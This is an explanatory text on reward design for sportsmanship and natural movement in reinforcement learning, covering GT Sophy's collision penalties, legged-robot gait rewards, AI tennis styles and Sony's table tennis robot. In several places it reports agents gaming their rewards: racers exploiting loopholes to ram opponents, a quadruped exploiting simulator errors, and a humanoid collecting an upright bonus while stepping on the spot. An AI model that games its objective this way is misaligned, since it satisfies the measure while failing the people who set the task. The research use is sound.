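Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team developed the collision terms. At first the team penalised every collision. In tests against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached. The penalty applied even to collisions that other drivers caused, so keeping away from everyone was a good way to avoid it.

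To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. In a test race just over a week before a public event in July 2021, the agents rammed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify the agents if they drove that way at the event.

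In the remaining week, the team switched to a small penalty for any contact, plus larger penalties for rear-ending and, at Sarthe, for unsporting collisions. They trained new agents with this reward and picked the best.

### Why a small penalty for every contact helped

A fault rule penalizes some collisions and not others. It may match the stewards' decisions on nearly all the collisions in a set of past races and still fail in training, because the agent's collisions will not resemble that set. If the rule leaves one kind of useful shove unpenalized, training makes that kind more common. The any-collision penalty needs only the game's contact signal, so it applies to every contact.

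A simple model shows how large it has to be. Let $g$ be what the agent gains from a shove that the fault rules miss, and let $c$ be the penalty for any contact. The shove stops paying when $c$ exceeds $g$. Now let $b$ be the benefit of racing close to an opponent, and $p$ the chance that doing so leads to an accidental contact. Close racing remains worthwhile only while $pc$ is less than $b$. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

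$$g < c < \frac{b}{p}.$$

Suppose $g = 2$ and $b = 1$. A clumsy agent that touches the other car in 60% of close encounters needs a penalty above 2 to stop the shoving and below 1.7 to keep it racing, so no value works. If better driving cuts accidental contact to 10%, any penalty between 2 and 10 works.

This fits Sony AI's explanation of why the any-collision penalty no longer made the agent timid. By then the agent was better at driving around other cars and had trained against better opponents. The larger penalties also helped because they already covered hard hits from behind, so the any-collision penalty only had to outweigh the gains from contact they didn't cover.

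The any-collision penalty was still not enough at Sarthe. When Wurman and colleagues raised it, the agent became very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision term.

In races at Sarthe between teams of four agents, the agent was notably more aggressive when trained without the any-collision penalty, even with the other two penalties in place. Test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsportsmanlike, and they said the same of an agent trained with no collision penalties.

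### The two races against people

In July 2021, four GT Sophy cars raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on three tracks. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans received one infraction. The humans won by 86 points to 70.

Before the rematch in October, the team enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and made small changes to the reward. The agents won by 104 points to 52. At Sarthe, where most of the incidents happened, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. Neither event had enough incidents to show whether the agents drove more or less fairly than people, but the results show that agents with these penalties in their training reward could still win.

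### Situations that random starts miss

Racing also requires skills that an agent seldom gets to practise. In a slingshot pass, a car follows close behind another on a long straight to reduce its air resistance, then uses the extra speed to pull out and overtake. The opportunity may come up a few times in a race or not at all, and it requires an opponent in the right place. The agent cannot reach some states without the cooperation of its opponents, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem.

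The basic training episodes put the agent on the track with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, at random positions and speeds. Random draws were very unlikely to produce a properly spaced starting grid, according to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022). If, say, each of the seven gaps between eight cars had a one-in-ten chance of being right, all seven would be right about once in ten million episodes.

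The team therefore asked a retired competitive driver which situations were likely to decide a race on each track, and started training episodes in random variations of those situations. At Sarthe, these were eight-car grid starts, slingshot passes against one opponent, and the final chicane (a tight sequence of bends) in light traffic. Each episode was limited in time or distance to keep practice focused on the skill.

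The starting positions were not enough to teach slingshot passes. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. The team used simple controllers to keep some opponents on chosen lines, so the agent practised passing on both sides.

The agent's errors also provided starting points. When it lost control during an evaluation at Sarthe, the system saved the state from shortly before and started new episodes from that state.

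Unlike the reverse curricula for robot arms, this training had no sequence of stages and included every type of situation throughout. An earlier agent for the same game did learn in stages. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021) found, in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, that this curriculum made learning faster and improved the final performance. They compared it with ordinary training, so their result does not show that stages work better than a mixture of situations.

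### Keeping rare skills in the data

GT Sophy's learning algorithm stored up to 10 million past experiences in a replay buffer and drew 1,024 at a time to update the networks. At first it drew from the whole buffer at random. The agent often lost a skill between one round of training and the next because the mix of situations in the data fluctuated.

If slingshot passes make up 2% of the buffer, a batch contains about 20 examples on average, but commonly anywhere from 12 to 29. The 2% also changes as new experience replaces old. The team therefore divided the buffer into eight to ten tables, one for each skill or group of situations, and drew a fixed share of every batch from each table. A table with a 5% share always supplies about 51 examples, however much other driving the agent has done.

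Wurman and colleagues measured what each part of the training contributed by removing parts and racing the resulting agents in teams of four against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy. A team score of 19.5 is a tie. The complete method scored 19.7, and the reduced versions scored between 14.9 and 19.4. The special situations, the separate tables and the passing reward all proved important.

In a separate test of slingshot passing, practising these situations made the skill more robust, but even with the complete method, the success rate continued to rise and fall during training.

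Separate tables do not help in every game. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) report in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* that they were important for Gran Turismo, while a successor that sorts experience by event made a negligible difference in the combat game Horizon Forbidden West. (Sony also used event-based tables for a table tennis robot.)

### How training opponents affected manners

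Many game-playing agents improve by competing against copies of themselves, but this was not enough for GT Sophy. In racing, unlike in chess, an opponent's mistake can lead to a penalty for the other player. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has only raced copies of itself does not anticipate this, hits the human from behind and gets the penalty.

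The team compared three populations of training opponents by training five agents from scratch against each population, then racing those agents at Sarthe against the October version of GT Sophy.

| Training opponents | Racing results | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers only | Middling | Many questionable collisions |
| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Uncompetitive | Avoided other cars |
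| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best | Fewest questionable collisions |

The built-in drivers did not vary enough to teach the agent how to handle other kinds of drivers. The accident-prone opponents taught it that being near another car usually led to a collision, so it kept its distance. Sony AI calls this "learned helplessness". In the simple model above, aggressive opponents raise $p$, the chance of accidental contact, so a penalty that allowed close racing at a lower $p$ now discourages it.

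Changing the opponents can change which policy is best under the same reward, because opponents are part of the environment the agent has to respond to, whereas changing the starting states in theory does not. The team ended up choosing the population of training opponents by hand.

### Choosing which agent to race

The reward and training alone did not determine the agent's etiquette. Performance kept varying after the agents had stopped improving overall, so one saved policy might be better at slingshot passes and the next in the chicane. The team saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, time off the course and collisions. The remaining policies went through a series of skill tests, and a committee reviewed the scores and videos. Finally, the best policies raced one another and then human testers.

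The human testers found faults that had not appeared in races between agents. Some agents timidly moved aside when a person lunged at them from a safe distance, a tactic no AI opponent had ever used.

The start at Sarthe was so difficult that the team used two policies there in October. One handled the first 2,100 metres, and a slightly more competitive one took over for the rest of the race. Even so, the leading GT Sophy car collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

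### What later versions changed

GT Sophy has since become part of Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) dates the agent's first limited release to February 2023 and its permanent release, with more than 340 cars, to that November. Version 2.1 added custom races in March 2025, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. Sony AI trained version 2.1 for greater sportsmanship but gives no measurements of the improvement.

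*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the newer reward terms used by its baseline GT Sophy agent. One collision penalty again applies when the agent is judged to be at fault, and it grows with the square of the difference in velocity. A constant penalty still applies to any contact. Two other terms encourage smoothness by penalizing large changes in steering angle and repeated changes in steering direction over a short period. The 2021 agent's controls had been much less smooth than those of a human champion.

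Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) give the weights for a similar reward in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*. Each metre of progress adds 1, and each metre gained on a nearby opponent adds another 3. Contact subtracts 6, plus half the square of the speed difference. If speeds are in metres per second and the contact lasts one step, a tap at a speed difference of 2 subtracts 8, and one at a difference of 5 subtracts 18.5. A tap that gains five metres on the opponent adds 15 in passing reward, which is more than the penalty for the gentler tap. A designer who wants to rule out contact would need a larger penalty.

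Lee and colleagues' agent drives from camera images and the car's own sensors. In races against the game's built-in drivers at Sarthe, it generally did better than a human champion but spent more time in contact with other cars. Lee and colleagues attribute the extra contact to chance differences at the first corner, where most of the collisions happened. GT Sophy, which received exact positions, had less contact there.

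Ma and colleagues asked whether a language model could write the reward instead. They told it to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The model wrote ten reward functions, a filter selected five, and the system trained an agent on each. A second model chose the best agent by comparing videos and driving data. One of the researchers then commented on that agent, and the cycle repeated, for four rounds in total.

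An agent passed the etiquette test if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten final agents passed when a person gave feedback, and three of them also finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model gave the feedback, only three of ten passed. All 200 of the model-written reward functions that the researchers analysed from the runs with human feedback included something about collisions, but turning those terms into good behaviour reliably still took a person who watched the results. The test measured only contact and time off the course, so an agent that blocked unfairly without touching anyone could pass.

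Capobianco and colleagues let the user decide how the agent should race. Their reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for style:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_{\text{style},i}.$$

Training varies the numbers $\theta_i$ from episode to episode and also feeds them to the network as inputs, so one network learns many styles and the user can choose between them after training. In Gran Turismo, the settings cover overtaking, defending, tyre wear, fuel use and aggressiveness. Saving tyres or fuel could postpone a pit stop by as much as 60%, but added two to three seconds to each lap.

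The user sets the agent's aggressiveness with two numbers, rather than with the weights in the formula. These numbers determine the size of a region around each opponent in which the agent incurs a penalty, and therefore how much room it leaves. Distance is much easier to measure than blame, but too large a region could bring back the timid driving of the early agents.

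## Walking robots and the search for a natural gait

A natural gait is harder to specify than fair driving in Gran Turismo, where stewards have a rulebook. Nobody has a formula for a natural walk, though almost anyone can tell when one looks wrong. Designers have either penalized whatever looked wrong or used recordings of people and animals to teach style.

### Odd gaits from a simple reward

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to run along obstacle courses. The reward was mostly for forward speed, with a small penalty on torque, the turning force at the joints. The humanoid, which had 21 powered joints, also earned a constant reward for every step it stayed on its feet. The bodies learned to jump over hurdles and gaps and to steer around walls, although the reward had no terms for these skills. The course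 design also helped, as a two-legged walker learned faster when the hurdles grew taller along the course than when high and low ones were mixed.

The humanoid often moved with what the researchers call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". They blame its many joints, which give it many ways to exploit gaps in the task specification or get stuck in a local optimum. Training runs that differed only in their random numbers produced quite different gaits. Some of these differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, but others did not, so the reward did not always favor one gait over another. A few runs on each course did produce good-looking movement.

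This reward is dense, so sparsity cannot be the only reason that rewards miss style. Without discounting, the speed rewards add up to the same total for the same distance, as with the three-jointed arm that earned reward for closing in on its target. A runner that flails its arms therefore earns as much speed reward over that distance as one that moves well. Only the torque penalty could make their total rewards differ, and it was small.

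In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for matching a commanded velocity. It learned to move by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, exploiting inaccuracies in the simulated physics. At three of the four speeds tested, it matched the command more closely than two robots trained with style rewards. The researchers considered the movement too violent to try on real hardware.

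### Penalties for whatever looks wrong

For comparison, Escontrela and colleagues also trained the robot with a hand-built reward from earlier work. It has two terms for matching the commanded velocity and 13 for style, including these:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Square of the body's vertical speed | −2 |
| Contact between the ground and anything but a foot | −1 |
| Contact force above a limit | −1 |
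| Change in the commands since the last step | −0.01 |
| Torque | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 |

The largest weight here is eight million times the smallest, partly because the quantities have different units. A designer therefore cannot tell from the weights which terms matter most.

One of the most common penalties, often called an action-rate penalty, is on changes in the commands. If $a_t$ is the list of commands at step $t$, the penalty increases with $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert$. Unlike a penalty on measured jerk, it needs no sensor readings. Another common penalty is on foot slip, the horizontal speed of a foot while it is on the ground.

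In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. ANYmal's motors act through springs and are hard to model, so the simulator used a neural network to predict the torque at each joint from the joint's current state and its states 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. Readings that far apart can miss very fast vibrations, so the team penalised abrupt commands to make such vibrations less likely. The muscle-driven table tennis arm needed its penalty on command changes for much the same reason.

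On the real robot, the learned controller followed random velocity commands with an average error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller. It also used less torque (8.23 against 11.7 newton metres) and less mechanical power (78 against 97 watts). It trotted, a common gait among four-legged animals, although nobody had specified a gait.

A second controller, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second and beat the robot's previous record by 25%. Its gait had long, uneven phases with all feet off the ground, which is uncommon in nature. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect this gait is one of several nearly optimal solutions. Penalties can remove the faults a designer has thought of, but several gaits may remain, and some look odd.

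Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to choose the penalties for walking and running. Choosing them for getting up after a fall took about a week. Standing up was easy to learn, but the team had to revise the reward several times to prevent hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts.

Reward terms that work for walking may not suit another kind of movement. Marot, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot*, replaced a humanoid's feet with children's inline skates. Under standard walking rewards it shuffled along on its wheels, which avoided the instability of rolling. They then added the term

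$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_{\text{body}} - v_{\text{wheel}})^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $v_{\text{wheel}}$ is the rolling speed of the faster skate, counting only wheels on the ground, and $\sigma$ sets how strict the comparison is. When a robot shuffles, its body moves forward faster than its wheels roll, so it earns less.

With this term, the robot learned to push off with one skate and glide on the other, without recordings of human skaters. In tests at commanded speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, its average speed error was 0.43 metres per second, compared with 1.47 without the term. At 1 metre per second, skating used about half as much energy as walking in simulation, but walking used less energy below 0.5 metres per second.

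The rolling term was one of 23 in the reward, so this result isn't evidence that a few terms are enough. The gait still wasn't quite human, because the robot pushed mainly with one leg despite the team's efforts to make it symmetrical.

### When the penalties start to count

A robot can also learn to stand still under a dense reward, because its clumsy first attempts at walking incur large penalties. Suppose a robot commanded to walk at 1 metre per second earns $e^{-\text{error}}$ at each time step.

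| Behaviour | Speed reward | Full penalties | Total | Total with 30% of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Clumsy walk at half speed | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Good walk at full speed | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Walking well earns the most reward whether the penalties are at full strength or reduced to 30%. At full strength, however, clumsy walking earns less than standing still, and a robot that never walks clumsily will probably never learn to walk well. Reducing the penalties to 30% removes this obstacle.

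Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor $k$ that grows during training, while the reward for the main objective kept its full weight. After each update of the policy,

$$k_{j+1} = (k_j)^{k_d},$$

where $j$ counts the updates and $k_d$ is slightly less than 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger, so $k$ climbs towards 1 without passing it. After $j$ updates it equals $k_0$ raised to the power $k_d^{\,j}$. With $k_0 = 0.3$ and $k_d = 0.997$, for instance, $k$ is 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. By the end, the robot is training on almost exactly the reward the designer wanted.

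This schedule advances at the same rate whether or not the robot has learned to walk. In the two-stage curriculum of Freitag and colleagues, the timing depends on learning progress. Training starts with the task reward alone and uses a critic, a network that predicts the return of each action. It switches to the full reward once the critic's predictions for the policy's own actions have stayed above a threshold for 20,000 steps.

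For a simulated two-legged walker learning to run, the automatic switch to a reward with penalties came after about 290,000 of 2 million steps. On the three tasks used to compare timings, it did at least as well as switching after an eighth, a third or half of training. All of these were better than applying the penalties from the start.

The method still requires someone to choose the threshold, which strongly affects when the switch happens. In some tasks, a policy that had succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second. All the experiments were in simulation. Freitag and colleagues also cite another team's three-stage reward curriculum that proved largely ineffective.

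Fu, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *PhySA* that a jerk penalty added late in training may fail to correct a jerky gait that the robot has already learned. This may depend on the task, since a switch halfway through training still helped in Freitag's comparison.

### Following a recording

Peng, Abbeel, Levine and van de Panne took the other approach in *DeepMimic* (2018). Instead of listing faults, they gave a simulated character a recording of the movement they wanted and rewarded it for staying close to the recording at every moment. The imitation reward is

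$$r = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}.$$

Each part is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The pose part, for example, is $\exp(-2E)$, where $E$ is the sum of the squared differences between the character's joint rotations and those in the recording. An $E$ of 0.1 gives 0.82, and an $E$ of 1 gives 0.14. The designer can add a task reward, such as one for hitting a target with a ball.

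Each episode starts at a random point in the recording, with the character in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. This is similar to a reverse curriculum, except that the starting points cover the whole recording from the beginning of training.

If a character learning a backflip always starts on the ground, it has to jump high, rotate fully and land before it can discover that a complete flip earns more reward than a failed one. If some episodes start in mid-air, it can learn the landing straight away, and it also learns that being upside down at that point in the flip earns a high reward.

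The researchers tested this by starting every episode at the beginning of the clip. The character never learned the backflip and instead made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Its return was not much lower than that of a character that did flip, perhaps because the poses before take-off and after landing are easy to match. Anyone who looked only at the return could have missed the failure. For walking, where episodes started made hardly any difference.

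Following a recording step by step also creates a conflict when an operator asks for a different speed. A robot copying a recording of a dog's trot cannot both obey the command and stay in time with the recording.

### A style score learned from a dog

Adversarial motion priors, which Peng and other colleagues introduced for animated characters in 2021, compare the character with a collection of recordings as a whole. The method trains a second neural network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. Its input is a pair of successive states $(s, s')$, and its output $D$ should be 1 if the pair comes from a recording and −1 if it comes from the robot. Training the discriminator means minimising

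$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(D(s,s') + 1)^2\big],$$

plus a term that stops $D$ from changing too sharply around the recorded movements. The robot's style reward is then

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big].$$

The robot gets a reward of 1 when the discriminator classifies its movement as a recording ($D = 1$), 0.75 when the output is an undecided 0, and nothing when the discriminator identifies the movement as the robot's ($D = -1$). As the robot improves, the discriminator trains on the robot's new movements and learns to detect subtler differences from the recordings. Because the discriminator receives only two successive states at a time, the robot doesn't have to match the timing of any particular clip.

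Escontrela and colleagues applied this to a real four-legged robot, the A1. Their recordings were 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd walking, running and turning, which they adapted to the robot's proportions. As in *DeepMimic*, episodes started from random states in the recordings. The total reward was

$$r = 0.35\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{style}},$$

where the task reward was for matching the commanded velocity.

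They compared robots by cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. At a value of 1, moving the robot one metre forward takes as much energy as lifting it one metre. The table gives the results in simulation, with the speed each robot actually reached in brackets.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Style learned from the dog | 13 hand-set style terms | No style reward |
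|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 (0.36) | 1.54 (0.41) | 14.03 (0.42) |
| 0.8 | 0.93 (0.77) | 1.37 (0.88) | 8.00 (0.82) |
| 1.2 | 1.02 (1.11) | 1.40 (1.28) | 6.05 (1.22) |
| 1.6 | 1.12 (1.52) | 1.41 (1.67) | 5.18 (1.61) |

The robot that learned from the dog used 21% to 32% less energy over the same distance than the one trained with hand-set reward terms. The researchers attribute the savings to the efficiency dogs have evolved and to the robot's ability to change gait. The physical robot switched from a pace (both legs on one side moving together) to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

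That explanation is plausible, but the comparison included only one hand-built reward, and a designer who cared mainly about energy could have weighted it differently. The dog-trained robot was also 4% to 10% slower than commanded. At 1.6 metres per second, its shortfall of 0.08 reduces the velocity reward by only about 8%, which slightly more doglike movement can offset. The weights of 0.35 and 0.65, which a person still has to choose, determine how much speed the robot loses in order to move more like a dog.

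### Asking a vision-language model

A designer without suitable recordings might ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to rate how good a walk looks. Fu and colleagues tested four such models, each on about 100 clips of a simulated humanoid. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration, with correlations ranging from 0.49 to 0.82 and averaging 0.66.

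Fu and colleagues suggest that these models rate large limb movements as confident and small, smooth ones as stiff. A still frame also contains no information about acceleration. The clips came from two differently trained humanoids, so part of the correlation may arise because the models score one of them higher for its appearance. Even so, such a score is not a suitable measure of smoothness.

Their system, PhySA, therefore keeps looks and smoothness apart:

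$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{looks}} + r_{\text{physical}} + r_{\text{prior}}.$$

The last term rewards poses that resemble motion-capture data, and it was the same in the conditions they compared.

To compute the looks term, the system sends GPT-4o twelve frames, covering 0.4 seconds, after every 200,000 training steps. It smooths the resulting scores out of 10, divides by 10 and subtracts 0.5. A smoothed score of 6 adds 0.05 to every step until the next query, whatever the robot does in the meantime, so the bonus cannot favour any particular posture and only changes the reward for staying upright.

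In an early trial with a higher weight on looks, the model gave scores near zero to a humanoid that was still falling over, and the humanoid learned to sit down. The team then cut the weight to a fifth whenever episodes averaged fewer than 100 steps. The learned score had caused the same problem as hand-written style penalties applied early in training.

The physical term handles smoothness. Training runs in four phases, and after each one a program checks the logs for stability, energy use and reward. If none of these has improved, the program may edit a reward term, for example by raising the penalty for driving the knees. It did so at three of the eight checks in the two main runs.

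| Experiment | Change in joint acceleration |
|---|---|
| Looks term alone | +136% |
| Physical corrections alone | −30% |
| Full system against an earlier method, Prompt2Policy, one run | −59.5% |
| The same comparison, three new runs | −7.2%, not significant |
| Full system against three other methods, three runs each | −26% to −32% |
| Full system in a different simulator | −1% to −2%, not significant |
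| Full system on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid | −1.7%, not significant |

The three new runs suggest that most of the 59.5% reduction, the most striking figure, was luck. The reductions of 26% to 32% are better supported, but they came with earlier falls. PhySA's humanoid fell after 74 steps on average, while the others lasted 116 to 186. Even in the best run, episodes averaged only 1.9 seconds.

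The models' bias toward energetic movement does not easily explain the 136%, because the looks term cannot directly reward a particular movement. Removing that term from the full system, or quadrupling its weight, made no measurable difference.

Lower acceleration didn't mean a more natural gait either. PhySA's humanoid kept its acceleration low by moving a few joints and holding the rest nearly still. Eureka, another of the methods, uses a language model to write the reward. Its humanoid collected the bonus for staying upright while moving its legs on the spot, and finished within 3 millimetres of where it had started. Its motion was still rougher than that of PhySA's humanoid, with 46% higher joint acceleration.

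The failed transfers show how much penalty weights depend on the setting. When Fu and colleagues retrained in the original simulator with a coarser physics time step, measured joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold, so a weight chosen for one time step may be badly wrong for another. On the G1, the bonus for staying upright required a height of 1.1 metres, copied from the original humanoid. The G1 stands only 0.79 metres high by the same measure, so it could never earn the bonus. Correcting the threshold fixed this, but the robot still did not move significantly more smoothly.

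### Tennis strokes from television

Walking repeats a short cycle, so a few seconds of recording can cover most of it. A tennis stroke has a preparation, a strike and a follow-through, which the player has to adjust to a moving ball. *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) describes AdaPT, a system that trains humanoids to play in the styles of Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer and Novak Djokovic. The researchers took more than 5,000 clips of each player from television broadcasts, reconstructed the body movements and adapted them to the robot.

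They measured style as the distance between the robot's joint positions and the player's, so a lower number means a closer match. The table gives success rates for rally shots in simulation, with the style distance in brackets.

| Method | Nadal | Federer | Djokovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion data | 97% (297) | 99% (299) | 99% (308) |
| Adversarial motion priors | 98% (172) | 65% (116) | 22% (67) |
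| Planner and tracker at fixed speed | 83% (5) | 82% (13) | 83% (6) |
| AdaPT | 92% (5) | 96% (6) | 92% (6) |

The robot trained without motion data hit nearly every ball, but it moved nothing like the players, and its joint accelerations were about three times as high as AdaPT's. With adversarial motion priors, the closer the robot came to a player's style, the fewer balls it hit. The researchers explain that this method has no explicit representation of the phases of a stroke, and that chasing the ball distorts the footwork. The score that worked well for a walking dog therefore does not work well for every task.

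AdaPT separates the two jobs. A planner generates a movement in the player's style, and a tracker makes the robot follow it. The planner also controls the speed, by blending successive poses of the planned movement:

$$\hat q = (1 - \alpha)\,q_{t-1} + \alpha\,q_t.$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 slows the stroke, and an $\alpha$ above 1 speeds it up. The robot can then meet an early or late ball by changing the stroke's timing without changing its form. The fixed-speed version had similar style but hit fewer balls.

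Motion data also helped the simulated robot learn to serve, which a success reward alone did not reliably teach. Without the data, the robot succeeded in 1% of serves from Federer's starting position and none from Djokovic's, because the racket meets the ball only within a narrow window and the robot could hardly keep its balance. From Nadal's more stable position it succeeded in 99.9% of serves, but only by keeping the racket pressed against the ball.

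Even with recordings to follow, a strong reward for striking the ball could make the robot skip the backswing. The team fixed this by marking the frame with the deepest backswing and rewarding the robot for matching the racket and wrist positions around that moment, at 50 times the usual tracking weight, while leaving the rest of the serve flexible. Without a reward for following the ball's expected path, the robot also tossed the ball too low, which made it easier to hit but harder to place.

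On a real Unitree G1, AdaPT hit 51% of rally balls on average across the three players and both sides, compared with 19% for the fixed-speed version. It succeeded in 34 of 45 serves, and a version of *DeepMimic* succeeded in 29 of 45. That difference could be chance with so few serves, and *DeepMimic* did better on Nadal's serve, succeeding in 12 of 15 attempts compared with 10 for AdaPT.

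## A table tennis robot that keeps smoothness out of the reward

Most of the walking robots got their style from the reward, through penalties or a score for resembling recorded movement. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, instead gets much of its style from a planning program that keeps the arm's movements smooth and from instructions about spin and placement that the policy receives as inputs. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system.

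### Results against people

In April 2025, Ace played seven matches under official competition rules. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), it won three of its five matches against elite players, who had each played for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game.

Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that Ace won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025. On 25 March 2026, it played three more professionals. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world in women's singles, half its matches against another, and a third of its matches against the other. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists eight professional opponents between February and April 2026, and Ace beat seven of them at least once. Some of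 those matches were internal assessments without outside umpires.

Before the 2026 matches, the team enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and retrained the robot on harder shots. The later wins therefore cannot be credited to the original reward alone.

### Rewarding a shot instead of a win

Ace's rally policies learned entirely in simulation. To reward them there for winning points, the designers would have needed simulated opponents who play like people, and they had no such model. They rewarded single shots instead. Each training episode starts with a ball on its way to the robot, and the reward depends on what the robot does with it. (In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the company's president says that the robot "plays against itself", but the published training procedure has no opponent.)

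| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Misses the ball | More, the closer the ball passes to the centre of the racket |
| Hits the ball but does not return it | 1, plus more the closer the ball comes to the table |
| Returns the ball | 3, plus terms for speed or height over the net, placement and spin |

The reward has graded terms for failures, so two misses rarely earn the same amount, and the robot can learn from them before its first successful return.

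The reward for most of Ace's policies still includes one movement penalty, proportional to how fast the racket is turning when it hits the ball. This penalty probably has more to do with reliability than with looks. If the racket turns at 10 radians per second, a timing error of 5 milliseconds changes its angle by nearly 3 degrees.

The reward terms for speed, placement and spin are a substitute for winning, on the assumption that fast, well-placed, spinning balls are hard to return. That assumption is only roughly right. Ace's serves came from a separate search, but we can still use them to check it. In the April matches, serves won points across the whole range of speeds and spins, and the fastest ones with the most spin did not necessarily win more.

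Varying its serves may also have helped Ace. It won 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, when it avoided repeating recent kinds of spin, and four against the professionals, when it favoured serves that experts had rated as difficult. This is weak evidence, because Ace played more matches against the elite players, who were also less skilled than the professionals.

### Spin and placement as inputs

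To be unpredictable in a rally, Ace has to be able to answer the same ball in several ways. Its main policy therefore receives three extra numbers for each shot: a desired sideways landing position, a weight $w_p$ from 0 to 1 on landing there, and a weight $w_s$ from −1 to 1 on spin. The reward for a return is

$$r = 3 + \eta\,r_{\text{speed}} + (1-\eta)\,r_{\text{height}} + w_p\,r_{\text{placement}} + w_s\,r_{\text{spin}} - r_{\text{racket rotation}}.$$

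The spin term is positive for topspin, which makes the ball dip, and negative for backspin, which makes it float. A negative $w_s$ therefore rewards backspin. The height term rewards the ball for crossing the net near a desired height, and $\eta$ switches between that and speed:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-T(w_s + 1/2)}}.$$

With $T = 10$, for example, $\eta$ is 0.99 when $w_s$ is 0 and 0.01 when $w_s$ is −1. A good backspin shot is often slow and low, so a request for strong backspin removes almost all of the reward for speed.

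The policy has to observe these weights. A ball with heavy topspin earns a bonus when $w_s$ is 1 and an equal penalty when it is −1. If both values were equally common and the policy could not tell which applied, the spin term would average zero for any shot and give the policy no reason to learn either kind of spin. Capobianco and colleagues used the same approach to let people adjust a racing agent's style.

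During training, a random procedure sets the weights. It first selects neither weight, one of them or both, with probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{-\beta}$ and $e^{-2\beta}$, or 67%, 24% and 9% at $\beta = 1$. It then draws values that tend to be near the extremes. The policy therefore gets most of its style practice on one strongly weighted skill at a time, which gives a clearer signal than a mix of weakly weighted ones. The team also stored rare shots separately, as it had for GT Sophy.

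In a match, Ace could draw the weights with the same procedure or use a program that chose them. One such program used a model trained on data from elite players to predict, from the opponent's previous ball and racket positions, which landing position and spin were most likely to win the point. So the aim of winning influenced Ace's shots through the choice of instructions during the match. The April robot had ten policies, three with adjustable weights and seven specialists with fixed ones. The 2026 version has a single policy with nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three kinds of spin.

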